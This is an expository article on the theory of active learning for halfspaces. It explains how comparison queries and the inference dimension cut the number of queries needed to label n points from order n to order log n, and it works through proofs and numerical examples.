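# Comparison queries, enriched queries and the inference dimension

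## Active learning, halfspaces and the cost of a label

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the algorithm chooses the examples that someone will label. In ordinary supervised learning, the algorithm receives random examples that are already labeled. An active learner starts with unlabeled examples and requests labels one at a time, choosing each example based on the answers so far. Theorists judge it by the number of questions it needs. For halfspaces, one of the simplest families of classifiers, that number can be as large as the number of examples, in which case choosing them gives no advantage. The learner can also use a comparison query, which means asking which of two examples has more of the quality at issue. In some cases, comparison queries reduce the number of questions for n examples from the order of n to the order of log n, and a quantity called the inference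 dimension determines which cases these are.

Researchers count labels because labels are expensive to obtain. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the example of speech recognition, where recorded speech costs almost nothing but a person must go through the waveform and mark where each phoneme begins and ends. The labeller can also be a powerful pretrained model, which Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos (2024), in *Active Learning with Simple Questions*, count among the sources whose answers take time or money.

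### The setting

An example is a point x in some space, such as a list of measurements. A classifier assigns each point a label, +1 or −1. A halfspace is a classifier that labels each point by which side of a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) it lies on. The label is the sign of a score function f(x) = w·x − b, where the vector w sets the boundary's direction and the number b sets its offset. If b = 0, the boundary passes through the origin and the halfspace is called homogeneous.

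The learner knows the class of candidate classifiers, such as all halfspaces in the plane, but not which one produces the labels. The classical results on halfspaces assume the realizable case, in which some classifier in the class labels every example correctly. The error of the classifier that the learner returns is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the same source. Any method can fail on an unlucky sample, so the learner only has to achieve an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, its confidence. The VC dimension d of a class is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For halfspaces, it is one more than the dimension of the space.

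A passive learner takes random labelled examples as they come. In the realizable case it needs a number of order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε.

Two papers from 1989 supplied the lower bound, and Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved a matching upper bound using a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the sample. To see where the 1/ε comes from, suppose two candidates disagree only on a region that holds slightly more than a share ε of the data. A sample of m examples misses that region with probability about (1 − ε)^m, and a learner whose sample misses it can only guess between the two. At ε = 1%, it takes about 300 examples to push the chance of a miss below 5%. Without realizability, the number of examples in the classical guarantee grows to the order of d/ε², which is the starting point for *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic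 Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026).

In pool-based active learning, the learner has a pool of n unlabelled examples and may make label queries, each of which returns the label of one example. Its label complexity is the number of label queries it needs. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple reduction to relate active learning to the passive bound. The learner draws as many unlabelled examples as a passive learner would need labelled ones, finds all their labels with as few queries as possible, and gives the labelled sample to the passive learner. If log n queries are enough to reveal n labels, the number of queries needed to reach error ε drops from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). The remaining problem is combinatorial, and is to determine how many queries are needed to find every label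 in a finite set of points.

### Binary search on a line

In one dimension a halfspace is a threshold, with every point on one side of a cut labeled positive and every point on the other side negative. The learner sorts the pool so that x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ and queries the two ends. If they have the same label, so does every point between them, and two queries are enough. If the labels differ, the cut lies between them, so the learner queries the middle point, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Each repetition halves the range that can contain the cut, so Kane and colleagues count at most log₂ n + 2 queries, or 22 for a million points.

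The learner queries 22 of the million labels and infers the rest, meaning that all thresholds consistent with the 22 answers agree on the label of every other point.

No other scheme could do much better. When the positive side is known in advance, a threshold can label n sorted points in n + 1 ways. A query with two possible answers cannot be guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining labellings, so some threshold requires at least log₂(n + 1) queries. For richer classes, Sauer's lemma shows that a class of VC dimension d can label n points in at most about n^d ways, so d log n queries would be enough if every query halved the list. Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (2004), asked whether such a generalised binary search always exists, and it does not, even for points in the plane.

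### Points on a circle

Let x₁, …, xₙ be distinct points on a circle in the plane. Sliding the tangent at any xᵢ slightly inwards gives a line that separates xᵢ from all the other points. Halfspaces can therefore produce at least these n + 1 labellings: L₀, in which every point is negative, and Lᵢ for each i from 1 to n, in which only xᵢ is positive.

Suppose the true labelling is L₀. Every query then returns "negative", which eliminates only the labelling in which the queried point is the lone positive. After n − 1 queries, one point xⱼ is left, and both L₀ and Lⱼ are consistent with the answers, so the learner must query xⱼ too. It therefore needs all n labels, where binary search would have used about log n.

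For halfspaces on the line, two negative answers determine the label of every point between them. On the circle, a negative answer at xᵢ leaves the labels of its neighbours undetermined, because the boundary can separate any one point from the rest. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) traces this difficulty to intervals on the line. An interval may contain just one of n points, and finding that point amounts to searching an unordered list. When the line is bent into a convex curve, halfspaces can pick out the same sets of points as intervals, so they inherit the difficulty.

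Even if the learner may mislabel up to k of the n points, Dasgupta notes, a similar construction still forces it to make on the order of n/k queries. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) uses the same argument for error ε. Dasgupta cuts the circle into about 1/ε disjoint arcs, each holding a fraction ε of the data, and lets the true halfspace cut off any one of them. To identify that arc with probability one half, a learner has to query points in about half the arcs, which takes on the order of 1/ε labels however many unlabelled examples it has. A passive learner in the plane also needs on the order of 1/ε labels. Distribution-free active learning of halfspaces, meaning learning with a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, therefore saves nothing beyond constant factors, even in two dimensions.

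The example's hard targets are very lopsided, and more balanced targets on the circle are easier to learn. If the positive points form an arc that covers a decent share of the circle, a few queries find a positive point and a negative one, and two binary searches then locate the ends of the arc. On a circle of a million points, an arc of 250,000 positives takes about forty labels, whereas a lone positive can take the whole million. Hitting an arc of k points takes about n/k evenly spaced queries, and the average of n/k over all k from 1 to n is only about ln n. That is why, as Dasgupta showed, a target drawn at random from all the labellings that lines can produce on the circle needs order log n labels on average. With one more dimension and one more point, however, the same construction also works with balanced labellings.

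Requiring the boundary to pass through the origin does not help in general either. If we add a third coordinate equal to 1 to each point (x₁, x₂) of the circle, the third entry of w acts as the offset b, so homogeneous halfspaces in three dimensions contain the whole planar problem.

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) generalizes the structure of this example into a measure called the star number. The star number of a class is the largest s for which there are s points and a base classifier such that, for each point, some other classifier in the class disagrees with the base at that point and agrees with it at the other s − 1. Thresholds have star number 2. Halfspaces in the plane have an infinite star number, because any number of points on the circle form a star with L₀ as the base classifier. In the realizable case, the label complexity grows like log(1/ε) if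 the star number is finite, and at least like 1/ε in the worst case if it is infinite.

That statement depends heavily on the phrase "worst case". In *Activized Learning* (2012), Hanneke proved that for noise-free labels, any passive method for a class of finite VC dimension has an active counterpart that needs asymptotically fewer labels, for every nontrivial target and data distribution. This is compatible with the lower bound because Hanneke's result holds the true arc fixed while ε shrinks, so finding the arc takes a constant number of labels and only the binary searches grow. The lower bound lets the arc shrink together with ε. The realizable assumption matters too. When no classifier in the class is perfect, Hanneke shows in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (2025) that the leading term of the optimal label complexity is always smaller than its passive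 counterpart, by a factor proportional to the error of the best classifier. Neither result helps someone who has a finite pool, wants all its labels, and cannot rule out a difficult target.

### Three ways out

The lower bound depends on three assumptions: the data may lie anywhere, the boundary may point in any direction, and the learner may ask only for labels of points in the pool. Dropping any one of them can bring the number of queries back to logarithmic.

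Most results in the literature rely on stronger assumptions about the data. For instance, if the examples are uniformly distributed over a sphere and the halfspace is homogeneous, a number of labels logarithmic in 1/ε is enough.

Another possibility is to restrict the classifiers. Confining the boundary's direction to a narrow cone is not enough, however narrow the cone, because the n points in the circle argument can all sit on a short arc. Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, therefore allow only D known directions, with D no larger than n, and place no condition on the points. The obvious method sorts the pool along each direction, runs a separate binary search in each, and then tests the D resulting candidates against one another, using about D log n queries. Their algorithm runs the searches jointly. A constant number of queries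 eliminates either one direction or a fixed fraction of the points, so the total is on the order of D + log n, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The main application is the decision stump, a rule that thresholds a single feature. With a million points and 50 features, the two formulas give about 1,000 and 70 queries, before constants, but the saving requires knowing in advance which few directions are possible.

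The remaining way is to let the learner ask other kinds of questions, called enriched queries. If any question were allowed, the problem would be trivial, because the learner could describe half of the remaining candidates and ask whether the correct one is among them. But nobody could answer such a question about a film or a molecule. Membership queries, which ask for labels on points the learner makes up, have a milder version of this problem, because an invented example may not look like anything a person can classify. Kane and colleagues conclude that a new type of query has to suit the annotator who will answer it.

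### The comparison query

The candidate is the comparison query, a kind of question that people answer all the time. Suppose a system is being built to learn which films a person enjoys, using a pool of films they have watched. A label query asks whether the person liked a given film, while a comparison query asks which of two films they preferred.

In the formal model, a hidden score function f determines the answers to both kinds of query. A label query on x returns the sign of f(x), and a comparison query on x₁ and x₂ returns which of f(x₁) and f(x₂) is larger. Two films with scores of 10 and 1,000 have the same label, so only a comparison query distinguishes them. For a halfspace, the score is proportional to the signed distance from the boundary, so comparing two points on the same side shows which is nearer the boundary.

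Comparisons cannot replace labels entirely. Adding a constant to f leaves every comparison unchanged but can flip any number of signs. For example, someone who ranks all their films may have liked all of them or none. Comparing two examples known to have opposite labels adds no information, because the positive one always scores higher. Sorting all n examples does not save queries either, since it takes on the order of n log n comparisons, while n label queries would reveal every label. Any saving has to come from a few well-chosen comparisons that determine the labels of many other points. The relevant measure is therefore query complexity, the total number of queries of all kinds.

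The model also assumes that a person's labels and comparisons come from a single score, so nobody prefers a film they disliked to one they liked. In the basic version, the answers contain no mistakes, even between films that are nearly tied. Kane and colleagues defend the realizable assumption by arguing that an annotator has limited computational power, so the rule in the annotator's head should be simple. This makes some simple rule plausible, but it doesn't establish that the rule is a halfspace in the features the learner has recorded.

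When the assumptions do hold, a learner can use label and comparison queries together to find the labels of any n points in the plane, including points on Dasgupta's circle, with an expected order of log n queries.

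## How comparison answers let a learner infer labels

Suppose 1,024 points are evenly spaced around a circle, and the boundary separates one negative point from the other 1,023, which are positive. As on Dasgupta's circle, a learner that asks only for labels may have to query almost every point to find the negative one. Comparisons help because the score keeps changing along the circle even where the label stays the same.

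If the circle has radius 1 and its centre at the origin, the point at angle θ has the score

f(θ) = R cos(θ − φ) − t,

where R is the length of the vector w, φ is the direction in which w points, and t is the boundary's offset. This is a sinusoid, so the score falls for half a turn and rises for the other half, and comparing two neighbours gives the sign of the slope between them. Say the learner numbers the points anticlockwise and finds that x₂ scores lower than x₁. The score is falling there, so the lowest point lies within the next half-turn, among the 512 points from x₂ to x₅₁₃. Comparing x₂₅₇ with x₂₅₈ cuts these to 256, and after ten comparisons only one point remains.

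The learner then queries that point's label. A positive answer means the whole circle is positive. If the answer is negative and the learner knows that the boundary cuts off at most one point, it has finished after eleven queries. Without that knowledge, it also queries the point's two neighbours. If both are positive, so are all the points beyond them, because the score only rises on the way to the top.

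The saving comes from how much information each answer carries. If a yes/no question gets the answer "no" with probability s, the answer carries on average

H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

bits. This never exceeds one bit, and it reaches one bit only at s = 1/2. Picking out one of 1,024 equally likely points takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The first label comes back "positive" with probability 1,023/1,024, so it carries about 0.011 bits. Each comparison in the search splits the remaining candidates in half and carries a full bit, which means that no other kind of yes/no question could find the point in fewer than ten. Labels become less informative as one side of the boundary gets rarer. When the rarer side holds a share s of the data and the learner wants an error below s, labels alone cost at least the order of 1/s queries, a bound that *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025)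 gives even for data spread evenly over a sphere.

### Inference and the cone rule

The search works because the points lie on a circle. For points anywhere in the plane, the learner needs a general way to infer labels from answers.

Suppose the learner knows the answers to all label and comparison queries on a set of examples S. Then S infers a point x if every score function in the class that fits those answers gives x the same label. *Near-optimal linear decision trees for k-SUM and related problems* (Kane, Lovett and Moran, 2017) defines inference in essentially this way. Whether S infers x depends on the answers as well as the points, so the same three examples may infer x under one true classifier but not under another.

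One rule does most of the work in the plane. Let p, q and r be positive points, and let q have the lowest score of the three. Then every point of the form

x = q + a(p − q) + b(r − q), with a, b ≥ 0,

is positive. These points fill a cone that has its tip at q and its edges running through p and r. The proof takes one line. Because the score is linear apart from its constant offset,

f(x) = f(q) + a[f(p) − f(q)] + b[f(r) − f(q)].

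The first term is positive because q has a positive label, and the two comparisons show that both brackets are at least zero, so f(x) ≥ f(q) > 0. The same rule holds for negative points with the signs reversed. In both cases the tip is the point nearest the boundary, which for negative points is the one with the highest score.

Let q = (0, 1), p = (−2, 2) and r = (3, 2), and suppose the learner wants to infer the label of x = (0, 5). Then p − q = (−2, 1), r − q = (3, 1) and x − q = (0, 4). Writing x − q = a(p − q) + b(r − q) gives −2a + 3b = 0 and a + b = 4, so a = 2.4 and b = 1.6. Neither coefficient is negative, so x is positive.

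The three labels alone would not have determined the label of x. The scores f = 3 − y and f = y, where y is the second coordinate, are both positive at p, q and r, but the first gives −2 at x and the second gives 5. The comparisons rule out 3 − y, because it scores q highest and they show that q scores lowest. In general, three positive labels determine the labels only within the triangle formed by the points, which is the part of the cone where a + b ≤ 1. Knowing which corner scores lowest extends the inference to the whole cone, including x, where a + b = 4.

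Further comparisons can widen the cone. If the learner also finds that r scores at least as high as p, then r − p = (5, 0) is another direction in which the score cannot fall. The point q + (r − p) = (5, 1) must then be positive, although it lies outside the cone through p and r. With many positive points, the inferred region starts at the lowest-scoring one and extends along every combination of these directions. In the plane, the region has only two edges, and two points fix the direction of each. *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) uses this to show that five points, the lowest-scoring one and two for each edge, preserve everything the answers on a larger positive set imply.

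### The linear-programming test

Finding the right cone by hand is awkward with many points or dimensions, but a linear program does it automatically. A linear program minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Here the unknowns are the entries of w and the offset t, so there are three in the plane. A positive label at q becomes the inequality w·q − t > 0, and a comparison that puts p above q becomes w·(p − q) ≥ 0. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) describes using the answers as constraints and w·x − t as the objective, where x is the new point.

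Multiplying f by a positive number doesn't change any answer, so the learner can fix the scale by requiring every point labelled positive to score at least 1 and every point labelled negative to score at most −1. It then computes the smallest and largest scores that x could have. The label of x is positive if the smallest score is above zero and negative if the largest is below zero. Otherwise, both labels remain possible, so the learner can't infer which is correct.

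In the worked example, the smallest possible score at x is 1. Without the two comparisons, that score has no lower limit. For example, a candidate that scores 1 at p and r and 100 at q fits the labels but scores −296 at x.

The test also finds every label that the answers imply. Whenever the answers force x to be positive, the duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that some non-negative weights on the answers prove it, as the weights 1, 2.4 and 1.6 did above. Some of these proofs combine positive and negative labels. For example, if q is positive and n is negative, the two labels are enough, without any comparison, to prove that every point beyond q on the line from n through q is positive.

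Each test runs in polynomial time, so checking a whole pool is practical. But the program treats every answer as correct, so a single wrong answer can make it infer false labels.

### A comparison as a label on a difference

Labels and comparisons can enter the same program because a comparison is itself a kind of label. When Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, subtract one score from the other, the offset cancels:

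f(x₁) − f(x₂) = (w·x₁ − t) − (w·x₂ − t) = w·(x₁ − x₂).

The answer to the comparison is therefore the label of the point x₁ − x₂ under the halfspace that has the same direction w but passes through the origin. If the true halfspace is homogeneous, the comparison gives the same answer as a membership query at x₁ − x₂.

A comparison can give the learner the label of the difference between two examples without showing anyone an invented example. Hopkins and colleagues illustrate this with sorting photographs of patients into healthy and diseased. Subtracting one photograph from another, pixel by pixel, produces an image that no doctor could diagnose. But a doctor can look at the two originals and judge which patient looks healthier, and if the score is linear, that judgment gives the label of the subtracted image.

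The identity, and therefore the cone rule, fails if the score is not linear. Suppose someone's liking for tea with s spoons of sugar is 5 − (s − 3)². One spoon scores 1 and two spoons score 4, so both are positive and one spoon scores lower. The cone rule would then infer that ten spoons are also good, but they score −44. Adding s² as a second feature fixes this, because the score is linear in s and s² together. Ten spoons become the point (10, 100), which is not on the ray from (1, 1) through (2, 4), so the rule no longer makes the false inference. This fix is only possible if someone has thought of the right feature.

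### An algorithm for half-planes

Kane and colleagues turn the cone rule into an algorithm for any n points in the plane. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw 30 points at random from those still unlabelled, and query their labels.
2. Compare the positive ones with each other to find q, the one with the lowest score. Do the same among the negative ones to find v, the one with the highest score. Together this takes at most 30 comparisons.
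3. Take the convex hull of the positive points (the smallest convex shape that contains them) and find the two edges that meet at q. Label every pool point in the cone between these edges positive. Treat the negative points in the same way, with the cone at v.
4. Start the next round with the points that remain.

A round uses at most 60 queries. Suppose, for example, that the pool is spread evenly round a circle and all 30 sampled points are positive. From the labels alone, the learner cannot infer the label of any other point on the circle. But the cone at q contains the whole circle except the two arcs between q and its nearest sampled neighbours, and these arcs average about a tenth of the circumference.

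However the points are arranged, a symmetry argument limits how much a round can miss. If we draw a 31st point along with the 30, the cones for all 31 depend on at most six of them: the two tips and the two points that fix the edges at each tip. If the extra point is not one of the six, leaving it out does not change the cones, and it lies inside one of them. All 31 points are equally likely to be the extra one, so the round misses it with probability at most 6/31, or about 19%.

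A round therefore leaves at most 19% of the remaining points unlabelled on average. The share left over exceeds one half with probability at most 12/31, since otherwise the average would be higher. This is slightly stronger than Kane and colleagues' stated guarantee that a round labels at least half of the remaining points with probability at least one half.

With their guarantee, each halving takes two rounds on average, so the expected total is at most about 120 log₂ n queries, or 2,400 for a million points. The 19% average gives a lower figure, because after seven rounds and 420 queries an average of about ten points in the million are left, and the learner can query their labels directly. For the 1,024 points on the circle, two rounds plus the leftover labels take at most about 160 queries on average. Following the slope took at most thirteen, but that method only works on a pool with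 a convenient shape.

Chance affects only the number of rounds. An unlucky sample gives narrow cones and wastes up to 60 queries. The algorithm still never assigns a wrong label as long as the answers are correct and the score is linear, because every label is either an answer it received or a consequence of the cone rule.

### Reliable learners

A learner is called reliable if every label it gives is correct, though it may also answer "I don't know". The idea goes back to Rivest and Sloan's *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (1988). One of their examples is a program that learns who counts as a dependent for income tax. It may be unable to classify an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died, but it should then answer "I don't know". A learner that always gave this answer would be reliable but useless, so Rivest and Sloan also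 require that, with high probability, the learner abstains on only a small share of examples. The share it labels is called its coverage.

The best rule for such a learner is to give a label exactly when all the classifiers that fit the answers agree on it. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) credits this result to El-Yaniv and Wiener. The label is safe when all the fitting classifiers agree, but if two of them disagree about x, either could be the true one, so any label might be wrong. Inference uses the same rule with comparisons added to the evidence.

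With labels alone, reliable learning can be impossible. When the data are spread uniformly over a circle and every queried label is positive, the learner must abstain on every point it has not queried, so its coverage is zero after any finite number of queries. Hopkins and colleagues prove that no finite number of labels guarantees coverage of one half in this case, even if the learner is allowed to fail occasionally. According to Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, researchers had largely dropped the reliable learning model by the early 1990s, discouraged by results such as Kivinen's proof that even rectangles take exponentially many examples to learn reliably.

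Reliability also has an advantage over an ordinary error bound, which covers only examples from the same source as the training data. The Alignment Forum post *reliable prediction* argues that such bounds are too weak when the data may shift and one mistake could be catastrophic, and calls for predictors that indicate when they may be wrong. The proof of the cone rule does not depend on where x came from, so an inferred label is correct even for a point unlike anything in the pool. If the data shift, the learner may have to abstain more often, but it makes no errors unless the score stops being linear in the recorded features.

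## The inference dimension and the logarithmic query bound

The half-plane algorithm works because most of the points it samples are redundant. Among any 31 points, at most six determine the two cones, and answers about those six determine the labels of the other 25. Kane and colleagues measure this redundancy with the inference dimension, which is defined for any class of classifiers and any set of allowed questions. A learner can label n points with order log n queries if the inference dimension is finite. If it is infinite, there are pools of every size on which comparisons save at most a constant factor.

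### The definition

The inference dimension of a class is the smallest number k with this property:

For every set S of k examples and every score function f in the class, S contains an example x whose label follows from the answers, under f, to all allowed queries on the other k − 1 examples.

If no k has the property, the inference dimension is infinite. When the learner may ask for labels and comparisons, "all allowed queries" means the labels of the k − 1 examples and every comparison between two of them.

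The example x is quantified last, so it may depend on f. For instance, suppose f is a threshold and the set is three points on a line. If all three are negative, the labels of the two ends determine the middle one. If only the leftmost is negative, the rightmost label follows from the other two, but the middle label does not, because the cut could lie on either side of the middle point. If the definition required a single x whose label follows from the others under every f, no set of any size would satisfy it for thresholds, since the cut can always fall right next to x.

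The definition guarantees only that a redundant example exists. The learner doesn't know f, so it cannot tell in advance which example to skip. The proof of the upper bound therefore has to turn this guarantee into a procedure.

If the property holds for sets of k examples, it holds for all larger sets. Any k members of a larger set include an x whose label can be inferred from the answers to queries on the other k − 1, and further answers can only eliminate more hypotheses.

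### Thresholds and half-planes

Thresholds on a line have inference dimension 3, using labels alone. Two points are too few, because when the threshold falls between them, neither label determines the other. With three points, if all the labels agree, the two end labels determine the middle one. Otherwise, the middle point shares its label with one end and differs from the other. The label changes only once along the line, so the middle point and the end that differs from it determine the label of the remaining end.

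For half-planes with comparisons, Kane and colleagues give a short argument that k is at most 7. Among seven points, at least four have the same label, say positive. Let q be the point with the lowest score among these four. The score rises from q towards each of the other three, so the directions to them fit within half a turn. The middle direction therefore lies between the outer two, and the cone rule determines the label of the point it leads to.

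They add, without a proof, that the exact value is 5. The same idea about three rising directions shows why five points are enough. (Assume that no two scores are equal.) If at least four of the five points share a label, the argument above applies. Otherwise the split is three to two, say three positive points and two negative ones. Let q be the lowest-scoring positive point and p and r the other two, and let u and v be the negative points, with v scoring higher. The score rises from q to p, from q to r, and from u to v. One of these three directions lies between the other two:

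- If it is the direction from q to p, then p − q is a combination of r − q and v − u with non-negative weights. The score therefore cannot fall between q and p, so p is positive. The same reasoning covers r.
- If it is the direction from u to v, then v − u is such a combination of p − q and r − q. The score at u cannot exceed the score at v, so u is negative.

Either way, the answers about four of the points determine the label of the fifth.

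Four points are not always enough. Let the true score be f = y, the second coordinate, and take the four points below. For each point, the last column gives another score function that produces the same labels and comparisons on the other three points but flips that point's label.

| Point | True score | Score function that flips only this label |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 1 | y − 1.5 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | y − 2x − 2 |
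| (−1, −1) | −1 | y + 1.5 |
| (1, −2) | −2 | y + 2x + 2 |

For example, y − 2x − 2 gives the first, third and fourth points scores of 1, −1 and −6, which match their true labels and order, but it gives the second point −2. None of the four labels follows from answers about the other three points, so k is greater than 4.

### VC dimension and star number

The inference dimension k depends on both the class and the kinds of question the learner may ask, whereas the VC dimension depends only on the class. For half-planes, the VC dimension is 3, but k is infinite if the learner may ask only for labels and 5 if it may also compare points. Allowing more kinds of question can lower k but never raise it, because every inference from the old answers remains valid.

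The VC dimension determines how many unlabelled examples the learner must collect to reach a given error, and the inference dimension determines how many questions it must ask to label them.

When the learner may ask only for labels, the inference dimension k is the star number plus one. A star is a set of points in which no point's label follows from the labels of the rest, such as the all-negative points on Dasgupta's circle. If the largest star has s points, then every set of s + 1 points contains a point whose label follows from the others, but some set of s points does not. Thresholds, for example, have star number 2 and inference dimension 3.

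Hanneke and Yang show that the star number is at least as large as the VC dimension, since points that the class can label in every way also form a star. The VC dimension gives no upper bound on the star number. One of their examples is the class of intervals with a minimum width w, on points between 0 and 1. Its VC dimension is only 2 when w is small, but its star number is between ⌊2/w⌋ and ⌊2/w⌋ + 2. For w = 0.01 the star number is at least 200, because an interval of that width can contain any one of 200 points spaced slightly more than 0.005 apart and miss all the others.

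### From redundancy to few queries

The upper bound holds for any class with a finite k. Let q(m) be the number of queries that a learner needs to find the answers to all allowed queries on m points. Then a randomised learner can label any n points with at most

2 q(4k) log₂ n

queries in expectation. The proof by Kane and colleagues has four steps.

*Most points in a large set are redundant.* For a fixed true score function and any set of 4k + 1 points, the label of at least one point can be inferred from the others, because the set has at least k points. We can remove that point and repeat the argument as long as at least k points remain, which removes at least 3k + 1 points. Each removed point's label could be inferred from the points still present, so it can also be inferred from all 4k other points in the original set. With k = 5, at least 16 points in any set of 21 have labels that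 can each be inferred from the other 20.

*A random sample therefore infers most new points.* If 4k + 1 points are drawn independently from the same source, each is equally likely to come last. The probability that the first 4k infer the last therefore equals the average share of the 4k + 1 points that can each be inferred from the other 4k. That share is at least (3k + 1)/(4k + 1), which is more than 3/4. So a random sample of 4k points infers, on average, the labels of more than three quarters of the source.

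The share of the source that a sample fails to infer is less than one quarter on average. If this share exceeded one half for at least half of the samples, the average would be at least one quarter. So with probability at least one half, a sample infers at least half of the source.

The learner draws 4k points at random from the unlabelled part of the pool, finds the answers to all queries on them, labels every point whose label those answers determine, and repeats the process on the remaining points. Later rounds do not stall, even if the easy points go first, because the definition of k covers every set of points, including those left by earlier rounds. Each halving of the unlabelled pool takes two samples on average, each sample requires q(4k) queries, and about log₂ n halvings exhaust the pool.

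The learner asks every question about a small random sample, and the symmetry argument guarantees that most of the unsampled points are redundant given the answers. The learner therefore never has to identify which points are redundant.

### What a million points cost

For labels and comparisons, the learner can query all m labels and then sort the m points by score, which takes at most about m log₂ m comparisons. The sorted list contains the answer to every comparison, so

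q(m) = m + m log₂ m.

For half-planes, k = 5 gives samples of 20 points and q(20) ≈ 106. With a million points, log₂ n ≈ 19.9, so the bound is 2 × 106 × 19.9, or about 4,200 queries. With the cruder value k = 7, it would be about 6,500. The specialized algorithm for half-planes had a bound of 2,400, partly because it looks only for the extreme point on each side and doesn't sort the sample.

Smaller samples reduce the total number of queries. In their paper on linear decision trees, Kane and colleagues use samples of 2k points. By the same argument, at least k + 1 of any 2k + 1 points are redundant, so a sample infers at least half of the remaining points on average. The analysis doesn't need to separate good samples from bad ones, because the expected number of remaining points at least halves each round. For k = 5, each round uses 10 labels and about 33 comparisons. After about 19 rounds,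 fewer than ten of the million points remain, and the learner can query their labels directly. The expected total is about 800 queries.

Lines can label n points in general position in n² − n + 2 ways, which is about 2⁴⁰ for a million points. Any scheme of yes/no questions therefore needs at least 40 queries in the worst case. The general method uses about twenty times this minimum.

Sorting m points can also take fewer than m log₂ m comparisons. Linear scores in a space of D dimensions can put the points in only about m^(2D) orders, far fewer than the m! orders that an ordinary sorting method has to distinguish when m is large compared with D. Kane and colleagues use a 1976 algorithm by Fredman, which exploits such restrictions, to reduce the number of queries in a round from order k log k to order k + D log k. With ten points in the plane, this saves no queries because the constants outweigh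 the gain.

They also show that the learner does not need random sampling. Any pool with inference dimension k contains a sample of order k + D log k points from which the learner can infer the labels of at least one eighth of the pool, whichever halfspace is the true one. If the learner finds such a sample in every round, its query bound holds on every run, not just on average. The learner knows the pool from the start, so finding the sample takes computation but no queries.

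Some applications can tolerate more queries but not more waiting. An annotation team, for instance, might answer a thousand questions in parallel but take a day to return them. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Ben-Eliezer, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) therefore extends the theorem to batches. In general, at most k of any m + 1 points are not redundant, so a sample of m points leaves, on average, at most k/(m + 1) of the pool's labels undetermined. If the learner chooses a number α between 0 and 1 and samples 2kn^α points, this expected fraction is below 1/(2n^α). At least half of the time, then, one batch shrinks the pool by a factor of n^α, and 1/α such reductions are enough to label every point. The expected number of rounds is at most 1 + 2/α.

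The drawback is that the learner must request all comparisons in a batch at once, instead of choosing each one based on earlier answers. With k = 5, a million points and α = 0.1, a batch has about 40 points and 820 queries, and the bound is about 16,000 queries in 21 rounds. Increasing α to 0.2 lowers the bound on rounds to 11 but raises the bound on queries to more than 120,000.

### The lower bound

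If each query concerns only a few examples, a large inference dimension means that a learner needs many queries. Kane and colleagues call a query t-local if its answer depends on the scores of at most t examples in the pool. A label query is 1-local, a comparison is 2-local, and the question of whether one example is more similar to a second than to a third is 3-local.

Suppose the inference dimension is k. Because k is the smallest number with the defining property, there are a set Z of k − 1 points and a score function f for which no point's label can be inferred from queries on the other points of Z. This means that for each point z in Z, the class contains a score function f_z that gives the same answers as f to every query on the other points of Z but gives z the opposite label.

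Let f be the true score function. A learner that makes fewer than (k − 1)/t queries asks about fewer than k − 1 points, so it never asks about some z. Both f and f_z fit all its answers, but they disagree about z. The learner therefore needs at least (k − 1)/t queries to label Z with certainty. This is the argument from Dasgupta's circle, except that each answer there eliminated one alternative to the true labelling, whereas an answer to a t-local query can eliminate up to t. A comparison involves two points, so comparisons can at best halve the number of queries on such a set.

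Allowing a few mistakes doesn't help much. Let Z have m points, with m at least 3, spread the data evenly over them, and let the true score function be f_z for a z chosen at random from Z. A learner that makes fewer than m/(2t) queries asks about fewer than half the points, so it misses z with probability at least 1/2. At least m/2 candidates then remain equally likely, and the learner picks the right one with probability at most 2/m ≤ 2/3. A wrong pick mislabels at least one of the m points, so the error is at least 1/m with probability at least 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. With ε = 1/m, the learner therefore needs order 1/(tε) queries to get below error ε with confidence above 5/6.

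The lower bound requires queries to be local. If the learner could ask whether a given group of points on Dasgupta's circle contains a positive one, it could find a lone positive point among n with about log₂ n questions by repeatedly splitting the group in half. Such a question can depend on all n points, so t = n and the lower bound falls to about one query.

The bound also assumes that every question is about examples in the pool. Wang and Dughmi point out that order log(1/ε) label queries are enough for half-planes if the learner may make up its own points. Made-up points bring no such gain for intervals on the line. Both classes have an infinite star number, so the star number does not separate easy classes from hard ones when the learner can query points outside the pool. Wang and Dughmi show that a natural extension of the star number also fails, and they offer a replacement only as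 a conjecture.

### The dichotomy

With queries of bounded locality, the two bounds together leave only two possible worst-case growth rates for the number of queries, log(1/ε) and 1/ε. For a fixed class and confidence, reaching error ε requires a pool of order 1/ε examples. If k is finite, the learner can label them all with order log(1/ε) queries. If k is infinite, there are sets Z of every size, so for any ε the data could lie on one with about 1/ε points. The learner would then need order 1/ε queries, as many as a passive learner up to a constant factor.

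For half-planes with comparisons, halving the target error doubles the pool and adds about one round, or 43 queries. A passive learner would need twice as many labels. The logarithmic query bound does not apply to halfspaces in three or more dimensions, because their inference dimension is infinite even with comparisons.

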